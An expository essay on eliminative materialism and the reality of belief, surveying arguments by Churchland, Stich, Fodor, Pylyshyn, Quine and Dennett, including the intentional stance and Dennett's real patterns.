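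The same move would have rescued phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off) and the four humours of medieval medicine. Churchland concluded that because the move works equally well for bad theories, it gives us no reason to think folk psychology is a good one. He accepted that the mind might be a functional organisation, but thought the correct account of it would resemble folk psychology about as little as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

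The parallel holds on this central point, because describing a role does not show that anything fills it. Lewis's definition of belief allows that nothing does. But the story supports elimination less than it first appears to. By the clever alchemist's definition, copper and silver are ensouled by mercury, since they shine, melt and form alloys. He has given up the spirits and kept a list of surface properties, so his claim is now true but not very interesting. Chemists would still drop his category because it groups materials that they need to distinguish. Things ensouled by mercury would then be like weeds, which exist even though the category is not a scientific one. If belief went the same way, people would still have beliefs.

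The role of a belief is also harder to satisfy than the alchemist's list. Suppose Maria reads on a sign that the shop shuts at five. Her belief should lead her to leave home by half past four if she wants milk, but to stay in until after five if she wants to avoid the shopkeeper. A single inner state has to be able to produce either behaviour, depending on what she wants, and researchers might discover that none does. So the functionalist about belief makes a riskier claim than the alchemist, and a more informative one if it is true. The chemists also had a better theory to offer, whereas Churchland could only sketch three imaginary successors to folk psychology, which he admitted lacked substance.

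Other philosophers defended folk psychology as an ideal of rational thought, which people could fall short of without refuting it. Churchland answered by extending his parallel with physics, since nobody thinks the gas laws tell gases how they ought to behave. We happen to value many of the patterns folk psychology describes, but not all of them. According to one of its laws, people who want something with all their heart and learn they can't have it will usually be shattered. Hardly anyone would call this prediction an ideal. The example counts against the view that folk psychology consists only of norms, though some of its other laws could still be both descriptions and norms.

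### Stich and the case of Mrs T

Stich (1983) argued from the way people sort beliefs. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, he described a woman he called Mrs T, who had worked for his family. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still often talked about it. Later she gradually lost her memory. A few weeks before she died, she could still answer that McKinley had been assassinated if someone asked what had happened to him, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

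Almost everyone Stich asked was sure that by then Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley had been assassinated. This is awkward for any theory on which a belief is an inner state with a certain causal potential, meaning all the effects it would have in combination with other possible states. Stich simplified the case by supposing that the illness had erased Mrs T's other memories and left her reasoning intact. The state behind her answer would then have kept its causal potential, because with her memories restored it would have led her to conclude, as before, that McKinley was dead. Such a theory therefore implies that she still had the belief, which conflicts with common sense. Stich inferred that the content we ascribe to a belief depends on what else the person believes.

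In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich proposed an explanation. When you say that Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury, you briefly act the part of someone who asserts that lead floats on mercury. You claim that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead you to make that assertion. Similarity comes in degrees, and Stich thought that we judge it by how the two states interact with perception, inference and action, what other beliefs surround them, and which things they are about.

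The context determines which kind of similarity matters most. Quiz show producers might decide not to ask little Alice what E equals in Einstein's equation, because she knows that E = mc². If they needed her to use the equation to solve a problem, they would be more inclined to deny that she believes it, since she knows no physics. Stich compared this to asking whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba, where the answer depends on whether the topic is climate or politics.

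His account also explains why nobody can name the day on which Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley had been assassinated. Her state gradually became less like ours. Ascribing beliefs stops working with people who differ from us even more. Stich cited a psychiatric patient who insisted, apparently sincerely, that he was Jesus Christ and also that he was a heap of dung. We are tempted to say that someone sufficiently disturbed could believe this, but also that, if his reasoning is that unlike ours, none of our sentences captures what he believes.

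Descriptions of what people believe are least reliable when those people are least like the person describing them. This is tolerable in folk psychology, which grew out of ordinary dealings between people who are much alike. It is a serious problem for a science of the mind, because psychologists study young children, people with dementia and psychiatric patients.

Hewson has disputed part of this account of the everyday concept. Stich held that what a belief is about often helps determine which belief it is. An American and an Englishman may both say "Chicory is bitter" but use "chicory" for different plants, and where the difference matters we count their beliefs as different. But in her experiments, Hewson found that people favour a narrow account, on which such outside facts do not determine what someone believes. If she is right, common sense is closer to what a cognitive scientist needs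 than Stich supposed. Her finding does not affect the case of Mrs T, which depends on Mrs T's other beliefs and not on what the name "McKinley" refers to.

### A psychology without content

Stich wanted psychologists to classify inner states by their syntax, meaning the formal or physical properties that determine what those states cause. A computer can follow the rule "from *if A then B* and *A*, write down *B*" by checking the shapes of the symbols, regardless of what A and B are about. A psychologist who described Mrs T this way would record that one state still produced her answer about McKinley, but that the states which had once led from it to conclusions about death were gone. The psychologist would not need to decide whether she still believed that he had been assassinated.

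This might make a better science, but it would not show that beliefs don't exist. Stich himself recognised this, since chairs and clothes are real even though no science uses those categories. Ramsey adds that Stich's replacement still contains states much like beliefs. If those states have similar causes and effects to beliefs, a psychologist who adopts the replacement has reclassified beliefs (kind dissolution) rather than eliminated them.

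Vagueness is a weak reason even for reclassifying. Stich supported his account with experiments on how people apply everyday concepts. People rate robins as more typical birds than chickens, for example, and agree more quickly that a robin is a bird. If this shows that we sort birds by their likeness to typical examples, sorting them that way has not harmed biology. Zoologists kept the category because birds share an ancestry and an anatomy that can settle doubtful cases. The question for psychology is whether the states we call beliefs also have something important in common. A syntactic theory might help to find it.

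Later, with Ramsey and Joseph Garon, Stich made a more direct case for elimination, based on neural networks that do not seem to store beliefs as separate items.

### When is a term empty?

In the 1990s Stich gave up the claim that beliefs don't exist, without accepting that they do. He had come to think that the choice between the two views depends on a theory of reference, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

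Their disagreement matters because eliminativists usually assume that a theoretical term refers only if its theory is roughly true. Hardcastle (1996), in *Eliminative Materialism, Eliminativism*, points out that causal-historical theories of reference contradict this assumption. On these theories, a word refers to whatever its use traces back to, however wrong its users were about that thing. People who took whales for fish were still talking about whales. If "belief" works this way, it could name some brain state even if folk psychology is badly mistaken.

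A causal theory may count too many terms as referring to real things. Priests who spoke of demons were often dealing with people who had real disorders, so a loose version of the theory might make "demon" a name for schizophrenia. By contrast, a strict version of the rival view says that a term refers only to what fits its users' description, which implies that people who thought the stars were fixed to a turning sphere weren't talking about stars at all. Philosophers test such theories against their intuitions about imaginary cases, and the intuitions conflict.

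Ramsey notes that Stich's doubt is as bad for realists as for eliminativists, because both assume that there is a fact about whether "belief" refers. He also thinks that the argument proves too much, since philosophers also have conflicting intuitions about what counts as a cause or a person, and few would stop distinguishing causes from non-causes for that reason. Even if we could clearly distinguish empty terms from terms for misdescribed things, we would still need to know what something has to be like to count as a belief before we could say which kind of term "belief" is.

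### How little a belief may need

Eliminativists generally set this requirement high. Patricia Churchland argued that beliefs seem to be built like sentences, since the belief that the president dislikes terrorists differs from the belief that terrorists dislike the president in much the way the two sentences do. She found it hard to see where anyone would find such a structure in the brain's spreading activity and firing rates. Daniel Dennett replied that such an argument refutes Fodor's theory of belief but not folk psychology.

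Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a more general defence in 1990, and Horgan made a similar one with George Graham. They held that folk psychology is a theory, but that its commitments are very modest. If so, it is compatible with a wide range of discoveries about the brain, and elimination, though possible, is unlikely. Someone who says that Ann took her umbrella because she believed it would rain is not obviously making any claim about how Ann's brain stores information, and might be unmoved to learn that it contains nothing like a sentence.

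This is probably the strongest reply to Churchland, because it removes most of the conflict with neuroscience on which his argument depends. But there is a limit to how modest folk psychology's commitments can be. Horgan and Woodward insisted that it gives causal explanations as well as helping with prediction. If that is right, Ann's belief must have helped cause her to take the umbrella, and evidence could count against that. A version of folk psychology that gave up this claim would be safe from neuroscience, but it would no longer explain why she acted.

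### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Many critics have thought they could dismiss eliminativism without any evidence about the brain. Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Saving Belief* (1987), was among those who argued that it refutes itself. In its simplest form, the argument is that to assert something one must believe it. Eliminativists assert that there are no beliefs, so they must believe this, which means there is at least one belief and they are wrong.

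The sentence "there are no beliefs" is not a contradiction, since it was presumably true of the Earth before there was any life. The critic must instead argue that nobody can truly assert it, because asserting it would make it false. The premise that asserting something requires believing it is too strong, since liars assert things they don't believe. The critic can repair it by saying that even a lie requires some beliefs and intentions, such as the intention to mislead.

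Churchland considered a version of the argument that does not depend on sincerity. It holds that an utterance means something only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate, so if there are no beliefs or intentions, the eliminativist's own words are meaningless and can't be true. He replied that an absurd result counts against whichever assumption produced it, which might be the critic's theory of meaning rather than eliminativism.

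He supported this reply with a comparison he credited to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that a substance called vital spirit made living things alive. One of them could have argued that anyone who denied vital spirit refuted himself, because if the denial were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless. This argument fails because it assumes that nothing can be alive without vital spirit, which is what the speaker denies. In the same way, someone who insists that assertion requires belief assumes what the eliminativist denies.

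The reply succeeds against the charge of self-refutation, but it leaves eliminativists with something to explain. Biologists can say what keeps an organism alive without mentioning vital spirit, but eliminativists have no comparable account of the difference between asserting something and making a noise. Hardcastle reports their answer that some successor state will play the role of belief, so they can "schmelieve" that eliminativism is true even though they can't believe it. Their opponents reply that schmelief sounds like belief under another name.

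The opponents have a point. If schmelief is about things, can be mistaken, and leads people to say what they schmelieve, it is close enough to the role of belief to pass Lewis's test, and eliminativists will have revised the concept of belief without eliminating anything. If schmelief is very different from belief, eliminativists still have to explain how it makes an utterance an assertion. Paul Boghossian has raised a subtler form of the objection, about whether sentences could mean anything if no mental state has content. But eliminativists can still answer the simple argument from assertion, because they don't contradict themselves by admitting that they can't yet explain what makes an utterance an assertion.

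## The case that beliefs are real inner causes

Jerry Fodor judged folk psychology by how much people can do with it, rather than by what it leaves unexplained, as Churchland had. In the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), he imagined a stranger phoning from Arizona to ask whether he would like to lecture there the following Tuesday. Fodor says yes, and adds that he will be on the three o'clock flight. Several days later, after Fodor has flown a few thousand miles, they meet at the airport. The stranger could easily predict this meeting because people who say such things usually intend to do them, and people usually do what they intend. Nobody could have predicted it by applying physics to the sounds on the telephone line. If Fodor had not arrived, a problem with the airline would have been a more likely explanation than a mistake in folk psychology.

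Fodor thought we overlook these successful predictions because they are so common, while the failures tend to be public and embarrassing. He gave no figure for how often the predictions come true, though psychologists have since tried to measure it. He argued that nothing else predicts nearly as much of what people do, and that the theory behind the predictions is therefore probably close to the truth.

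He also denied that the theory is just a stock of proverbs. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Hermia finds her lover Lysander gone and infers that his rival Demetrius has killed him. There is no rule that rivals kill each other, so she has to combine several assumptions, for instance that Demetrius thinks Lysander stands in his way, and that people try to do what they think will get them what they want. A proverb such as "Red sky at night, sailor's delight" links one visible thing directly to another. Hermia's inference goes through several unobserved states that affect one another, which is how theories in the developed sciences tend to work.

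Hermia is wrong because a fairy has interfered. Critics complain that defenders of folk psychology can excuse any failure like this. If "people do what they intend, other things being equal" means only that they do it unless they don't, it predicts nothing. Fodor replied that geologists have the same difficulty. A winding river wears away its outer bank, unless it freezes or someone builds a dam. That rule is informative even though geologists can't list all the exceptions in geological terms. Similarly, some exceptions to folk psychology may have to be explained in other terms, as when a neurologist explains why a man with brain damage no longer recognises his friends.

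This answers the objection that exceptions make a rule empty. But a geologist can usually find the dam, whereas a folk psychologist sometimes can only say that the person must have changed his mind, which explains little without some other sign that he did.

### Three conditions for positing beliefs

Fodor needed a way to tell whether a scientific psychology had kept beliefs or replaced them. He stipulated that it has kept them if it posits states that meet three conditions:

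- **Content:** the states can be true or false, as beliefs are, or satisfied or frustrated, as desires are.
- **Causal powers:** the world causes them, they cause one another, and they cause behaviour.
- **Familiar generalisations:** most of what common sense implicitly says about how beliefs and desires work is true of them.

A belief has to be a single state with both content and causal powers. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true because of what Claudius did, and it makes Hamlet treat his mother badly. It also leads him to believe that somebody killed his father, which follows logically. Fodor found it striking that one thought so often causes another that it also supports. When Sherlock Holmes recounts the thoughts that led him to suspect a snake, he tells Watson both how he came to suspect it and why the suspicion is reasonable.

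Fodor declined to say how much of common sense must survive to meet the third condition. He wanted at least some of it to survive, preferably a lot, and he expected psychologists to find that much of the rest was wrong.

In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) accepted these conditions for the sake of argument but suspected that Fodor's own psychology failed two of them. The difficulty comes from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. A planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. A woman on Earth and her exact double there both say "Water is wet". Her belief is about H₂O and her double's is about XYZ, so the beliefs differ in content even though the two women's heads are the same inside.

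Fodor thought that a science of inner causes should put the two women in the same class. He therefore proposed that their thoughts share a "narrow content", a rule that gives the content the thought would have in each environment. But such a rule isn't true or false until someone specifies an environment. Jones and colleagues concluded that states classified in this way probably fail the first and third conditions. Fodor could reply that every actual thought occurs in some environment, so it still has an ordinary content however psychologists classify it. That seems right, but then the contents in his science would not be the ones people mention when they explain each other. Fodor gave up narrow content in the 1990s.

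### The emergency call

Fodor's success argument would be weaker if some other science could make the same predictions. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument that physics and physiology can't. In his example, a pedestrian sees a car skid and hit a pole. He looks in at the driver, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict that he will dial another 1, by assuming that he believes someone is hurt, wants to get help and knows which number to call.

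Suppose a scientist has a complete physical description of the pedestrian and his surroundings. In principle she could calculate that his finger will press the 1, without mentioning beliefs. But another witness may only hear the crash, and a third may learn of it from a child who speaks Spanish. One witness may dial with his thumb, and another may ask a shopkeeper to ring. The scientist could calculate each of these outcomes separately, but her account would leave out the generalisation that covers them all: people who believe there has been an accident, and want to help, tend to call for help. She can't state it in physical terms, because the events that produce the belief share no physical property that sets them apart from everything else, and neither do the movements that count as calling for help.

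She would also fail to explain why very similar scenes can have different results. If the pedestrian thought he was watching a film stunt, he wouldn't call anyone, even though almost the same light would reach his eyes.

In a later essay, *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn pointed out that even behaviourists rely on this kind of generalisation. When they need volunteers, they put up a poster offering payment to anyone who comes to a certain room at a certain time. They know that the poster's layout and wording hardly matter, as long as its sentences have the right meaning for its readers.

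An eliminativist can accept all this and reply that physics is not the only alternative to folk psychology, since some abstract vocabulary that nobody has yet invented might capture the same pattern. Speech recognition makes this reply more plausible than it was in the 1980s. Fodor observed that utterances of the same word have no acoustic property in common, and he said this was why engineers couldn't build a typewriter that takes dictation. Engineers have since built one by training networks on recordings, without first finding such a property. But people had usually transcribed those recordings beforehand, so the categories still came from human listeners.

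Stich's syntactic psychology is a more developed candidate. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* questions whether cognitive scientists who build computer models need a separate level of description for content, since formal rules about symbols produce a program's sensible behaviour. This is a good point about a single machine, because a programmer who knows the rules and the symbols can predict what the machine will do without knowing what the symbols are about. But two witnesses to the accident might store what they learned in different symbols. To explain why both call for help, a psychologist has to group those symbols together, and the obvious thing they share is that both are about an accident. Fodor therefore held that the laws of psychology mention content, while the mechanisms that make the laws true work on symbols.

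A new term for whatever state the witnesses share would face the same objection as "schmelief", that it is belief under another name. Sights, sounds and sentences that indicate an accident would have to produce the state, and the state would have to lead a helpful person to call an ambulance and a getaway driver to leave before the ambulance arrives. Such a state would nearly meet Fodor's three conditions. Pylyshyn's argument doesn't rule out a real rival, which would have to predict the same behaviour without separating what people take to be true from what they want.

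Nor does it show that beliefs exist. Fodor admitted in a footnote that a theory might be both indispensable and false.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor proposed that people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols with a grammar. To believe that it will rain is to have a symbol with that meaning stored in what he called one's "belief box". To hope that it will rain is to have the same symbol in one's "hope box". The boxes are a figure of speech for the different effects that beliefs and hopes have. On this view, thinking is a process in which some symbols cause others.

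This proposal offers an explanation of why thoughts tend to cause the thoughts they support. Pylyshyn used the example of someone who knows that John is married to Mary or to Susan, and then learns that he is not married to Susan. A machine can draw the conclusion with a rule about shapes:

1. Find a line of the form "P or Q".
2. Look for another line that consists of "not" followed by the same Q.
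3. If there is one, write down P.

If the lines the machine starts with are true, the line it writes is true too. This works because some relations of meaning can be matched by relations of form, as logicians have shown. Fodor compared the form of a symbol to the shape of a key, which determines which locks it will open. Stich had used the same fact, that a symbol's form determines its effects, to argue that psychologists could ignore content. Fodor thought it showed how a physical process could respect the content of symbols without anything in the head having to read them.

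In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn added an argument from what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three parts in a different order. If each thought were a single unstructured state, like a warning light on a dashboard, it would be a coincidence that people who can have one can have the other. Structure also explains how a finite brain can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this structure, because their units are related only by how strongly each excites or inhibits others.

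Later experiments partly supported them. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice", along with the single word "jump". The networks then almost always failed on "jump twice". In 2023, however, Lake and Baroni trained another network on a long series of small artificial languages, and it interpreted new combinations of words about as well as people did. So a system can become systematic through training, without anyone building in a language of thought. The network may have developed something like structured symbols, but showing this would need separate evidence.

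Dennett had raised a different problem, using the example of a chess program whose designer said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, since an opponent could chase the queen around the board, but no symbol in the rival program meant anything like that. Fodor replied that a thought needs its own symbol only when having that thought is a step in a mental process. The program needs symbols for the positions it considers, but its early queen moves can result from how it handles those symbols. Some rules also have to be built into the machinery, since a machine that contained only written rules would do nothing.

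The reply is consistent, but it narrows the theory. Most people believe that there are no elephants in their kitchen, though few have ever had the thought. Fodor treated such beliefs as tendencies to form the relevant symbol. He compared his theory to chemistry, which identifies pure water with H₂O and isn't refuted by the impurities in river water. The theory would then not strictly apply to many of the beliefs we mention every day.

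### Evidence for a language of thought

Fodor used to defend his theory as "the only game in town". In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued more modestly that it is the best one. They accepted that the mind also uses images, associations and perhaps processes like those of deep neural networks, but argued that six properties of language-like symbols keep turning up together across cognitive science.

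| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | A representation has separate parts, so one can be lost while the others remain |
| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same in different roles, like "John" in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
| Predicate-argument structure | Some parts pick out things and others say something about them |
| Logical operators | There are symbols that work like "not", "or" and "if" |
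| Inferential promiscuity | A representation can be used in many kinds of inference, not just one task |
| Abstract content | A representation can stand for a kind of thing, however it looks or sounds |

Some of the evidence comes from vision. People who see an item on a moving object name it faster if it reappears on the same object, which suggests that the visual system stores a separate record of each object. The advantage persists when a word is replaced by a picture of what it names, so the record seems to contain something more abstract than an image. People can also forget an object's colour while remembering which way it was tilted. In another experiment, viewers watching for a picture of a knife in a cup were prone to respond by mistake to a phone in a basket, as if they had registered "in" separately from the two objects.

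Other evidence concerns reasoning before language. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects whose top halves looked the same. Both objects went behind a screen, and a cup then scooped one out, with only the object's top showing. Once the infants saw which object was still behind the screen, they could in principle work out which was in the cup, by the same "P or Q, not Q" reasoning as in the case of John's marriage. They looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong object.

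The third kind of evidence concerns automatic reactions, which many psychologists had attributed to mere association. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) told people about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and damaged them, and people's automatic reactions to him became negative. When they learned that he had been rescuing children from a fire, those reactions became positive. Mere association should have left him linked with breaking and damage. The change is easier to explain if people had stored what he did in a form they could reinterpret when they learned a new fact.

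Critics replied in the same journal. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argued there is no good evidence that infants or animals reason with "or" and "not". An infant might instead settle on one guess about what is in the cup and revise it after seeing the other object. If she is right, one of the six properties is missing in creatures without language, and the claim that the six go together is weaker.

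David Chalmers accepted that thoughts have structure, but objected that this is only half of Fodor's view. The other half is that thinking consists of operations on symbols according to their form, and he thought the new evidence did not support it. Fodor himself had separated the two doctrines in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). The objection matters because it was the second doctrine that explained why the causal relations between thoughts fit their content.

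Adina Roskies and Colin Allen suggested that the language of thought may be a useful simplification of processes that don't really meet its requirements. On that view, it would be an idealization, like a point mass in physics, rather than something real, like light.

Some of these experiments also study states that are not beliefs in the everyday sense, such as the file that the visual system keeps on a moving object for a second or two. The work on snap judgements comes closest to studying beliefs, because people's reactions changed in response to something they had been told and accepted. Together, the experiments make it likely that the mind contains structured states with content, but they don't yet show that those states work as folk psychology says beliefs do.

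### Does success imply truth?

De Brigard (2007), in *What Was I Thinking?*, set out the argument from success: folk psychology is successful, and successful theories are true, so folk psychology is true. Churchland attacked the first premise, but De Brigard defended it and attacked the second.

History gives some reason to doubt that successful theories are true. For over a thousand years astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativists also often point out that people tend to overrate a familiar theory's success and dismiss its failures until they have an alternative.

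The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected more generally that scientists can choose only the best of the explanations they have thought of, and all of those may be false. He argued that to explain a theory's success, we need only suppose that it is right about what we can observe. De Brigard applied this to folk psychology, arguing that it may be accurate about what people do without giving us enough reason to believe in the inner states it mentions.

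In 2001, Philip Kitcher defended the inference from a theory's success to its truth with an example from Galileo. To convince people that they could trust his telescope about the heavens, Galileo had them look at distant ships and buildings, which they could later inspect close up. The telescope proved accurate wherever they could check it, and they had no reason to think it would be less accurate further away. Kitcher argued that we can check the link between success and truth in a similar way. When we watch someone use a map of a town we know, we can see that she keeps finding her way because the map is right. We have no reason to think this link fails when a theory concerns things too small or too hidden to observe.

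This argument creates some difficulty for van Fraassen, who has to explain why the limits of human eyesight should matter so much. It is less effective against an eliminativist, who can point out that Kitcher's evidence consists of people succeeding because they have accurate beliefs. It also supports the existence of beliefs less strongly than that of germs or atoms, which scientists can detect with instruments that don't depend on the theories in question. De Brigard wanted that kind of access before accepting that inner beliefs exist. Asking someone what she believes doesn't provide it, since we rely on folk psychology to interpret her answer.

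In earlier work, Kitcher had dealt with cases like Ptolemy's by arguing that a theory's success supports only the parts that produce it. Vickers (2019), in *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism*, likewise defends only a restricted, "local" version of the inference, and accepts that the restrictions have a drawback. For folk psychology, the drawback is that success supports much less than Fodor wanted. The stranger's prediction relied on Fodor having some lasting state that was about the three o'clock flight and would get him onto it, but that state didn't have to be a sentence in his head. An instrumentalist would go further and say the prediction required only that Fodor behave as if he had such a state.

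## The case that belief talk is an instrument of prediction

Quine did not think the usefulness of belief terms shows that beliefs exist. In *Word and Object*, he granted that we can't do without such terms in practice, but he kept them out of any account of the "true and ultimate structure of reality". Such an account would describe only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms, and would report speech only by direct quotation. For everyday purposes, and for untangling many logical puzzles, he was content to keep saying what people believe. He called this policy the double standard.

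Quine objected to how we arrive at belief reports. When we quote a woman word for word, we record a physical event, almost as we might record a bird call, but when we report that she said it would rain, we imagine ourselves in her state of mind and say what would come naturally to us there. Quine thought that all attitude reports are performances of this kind, including our reports of what a mouse wants. Stich's account of belief reports is similar. How faithful a performance has to be depends on why we are giving it, and Quine saw no fixed standard for that.

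Quine also agreed with the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano that nobody can define attitude terms without using others of the same family. For example, defining "he believes there is a rabbit" as "he would assent to a sentence that means there is a rabbit" uses "means", which belongs to that family. Brentano concluded that the mind needs its own science, but Quine thought such a science would be empty. His view rested on his claim that translation is indeterminate. Two linguists could write manuals that both fit everything the speakers of a language would ever say, yet one could translate a word as "rabbit" and the other as "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine held that no further fact would make either translation right. If so, when we report exactly what a speaker believes, we claim more than the facts can settle.

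The double standard does not explain why belief talk succeeds. If belief reports are only performances, it is odd that a stranger on the telephone can use them to predict which day Fodor will arrive in Arizona. Dennett accepted much of Quine's view and tried to explain that success.

### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics to trace the currents through its circuits. This would work in principle, but no one could finish the calculation. From the design stance, we work out from the program what the machine will do, assuming that nothing breaks. Even in 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to predict this way.

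An opponent's best hope is therefore the third method, the intentional stance, in which she treats the machine as a rational agent. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. The computer ought to believe that the pieces are where they are, and that taking your knight would cost it a rook a few moves later.
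3. Work out what it ought to want. The computer ought to want to win, and so to keep its rook.
4. Predict that it will do what best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. It will leave your knight alone.

The prediction is riskier than one from physics, because it assumes both that the machine is working and that the program is good. It is also often incomplete. In a typical position only about half a dozen of the legal moves have any merit, and the intentional stance lets us ignore the others, but it may not be enough to predict which of the half dozen the computer will choose.

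We ascribe beliefs to people by much the same rule. Dennett says we credit them with all the truths that matter to their interests and that their experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, we need an extraordinary story before we accept that he didn't know it was loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true ones. For example, someone may believe a lie because she rightly thinks that the liar is clever and has no reason to deceive her. Dennett mentions a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet and asked whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. We hesitate to say he really believed that rabbits were birds, because we can't see how he could have come to believe it.

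In 1971 Dennett dismissed the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. We make the same calculation, he pointed out, whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Ten years later he made a bolder claim, that a true believer is simply any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance. (This lets in thermostats, though only at the bottom of a long scale.)

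An obvious objection is that this view would make anything a believer. A lectern never moves, so we could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answered that this ascription doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict before. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we made up the belief and desire to match.

### What the Martians miss

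Dennett may seem to have made belief depend on our ignorance, since if we were better at physics, we would not need the intentional stance for the chess computer or for each other. Robert Nozick pressed this point by imagining Martians who can predict everything we do by computing the movements of our particles. To them we would be as simple as thermostats are to us, which raises the question of whether, from their point of view, we would have any beliefs.

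Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real regularity in the world, however good their physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But they don't see that he, or another broker, could have placed the order in countless other ways with much the same effect on the market. Pylyshyn used the emergency call to show that physics leaves out such generalisations. Dennett added that they exist whether or not a particular observer needs them.

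He also imagined a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers her telephone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and should pick up some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. Unless the Martian also thinks in terms of beliefs and wants, the human's success will look like magic to him, because she knows nothing about the junction.

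The contest shows that there is an efficient way to predict what the Gardners will do, but it doesn't show that this way is the best one. Dennett needed a general account of when a pattern is real, and he gave one ten years later.

### A pattern in 900 dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used a program to print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which made five black squares with white gaps between them. It also reversed some dots at random, from 1% in the clearest frame to 50% in the worst.

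We can send someone an exact copy of any frame by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits at one bit per dot. Or we can send the rule and a list of exceptions. Suppose the rule takes 40 bits and the number of exceptions takes another 10. We could then give the position of each exception in 10 bits, which are enough to distinguish 1,024 positions. A better code uses a numbered catalogue, agreed beforehand, of every possible set of that many exceptions. We then send the catalogue number of the right set instead of the separate positions.

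| Dots reversed | Number of exceptions | Bits for the rule and each position | Bits for the rule and a catalogue number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 140 | 120 |
| 10% | 90 | 950 | 468 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,300 | 776 |
| 33% | 297 | 3,020 | 869 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,550 | 945 |

When the program has reversed a tenth of the dots, the first code is longer than the plain 900 bits, but the second is only about half that length. A pattern can therefore be present even when a clumsy code fails to shorten the data. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. When the program has reversed half the dots, the rule no longer shortens the description and the pattern is gone.

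Ordinary image files behave the same way. Geometry Matters describes six checkerboard pictures by Tyler Millhouse, each with more noise than the last. Every picture took up 65 kilobytes before compression, and afterwards they took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

Often we don't need an exact copy. It may be enough to know that a frame has five squares with a quarter of its dots reversed, without knowing which dots. Folk psychology works the same way. "Ann wants to stay dry and believes it will rain" is a very short description of what she will do this morning. It leaves out how she will hold the umbrella, and descriptions like it are sometimes wrong.

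Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, as an example closer to belief. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Yet certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across it, and people who know about gliders can predict what large arrangements will do without checking every cell. Mathematicians have proved that gliders and other shapes could be arranged into a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. We could predict its next move by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by looking for a good chess move. The pattern that makes the second method work consists only of cells following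 the rule, but someone who misses it has far more calculating to do.

### More than a fiction

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith criticised the comparison because he thought centres of gravity are useful fictions, and Fred Dretske because he thought they are perfectly real. Dennett answered by defining the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use. If we call centres of gravity real and the lost-sock centre bogus, it is because centres of gravity let us describe real forces simply. Dennett thought beliefs deserve to be called real for the same sort of reason.

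Whether the intentional stance is useful is also a matter of fact. We can choose whether to adopt it, but not whether its predictions come true. Astrologers also think they see patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarked that people have got rich by selling those patterns and never by betting on them.

This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs are only an observer's interpretation, but Dennett's test for a real pattern is lenient. The category "weed" would pass it, since anyone who knows which plants gardeners call weeds can predict which ones they will pull up. So a psychologist could accept that belief is a real pattern and still replace the category with a better one. Churchland expected neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better that people would abandon folk psychology. Dennett thought this possible but unlikely. A description in terms of neurons would predict some of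 what folk psychologists dismiss as noise, but it would be so long and hard to use that few people would find the extra accuracy worth the effort.

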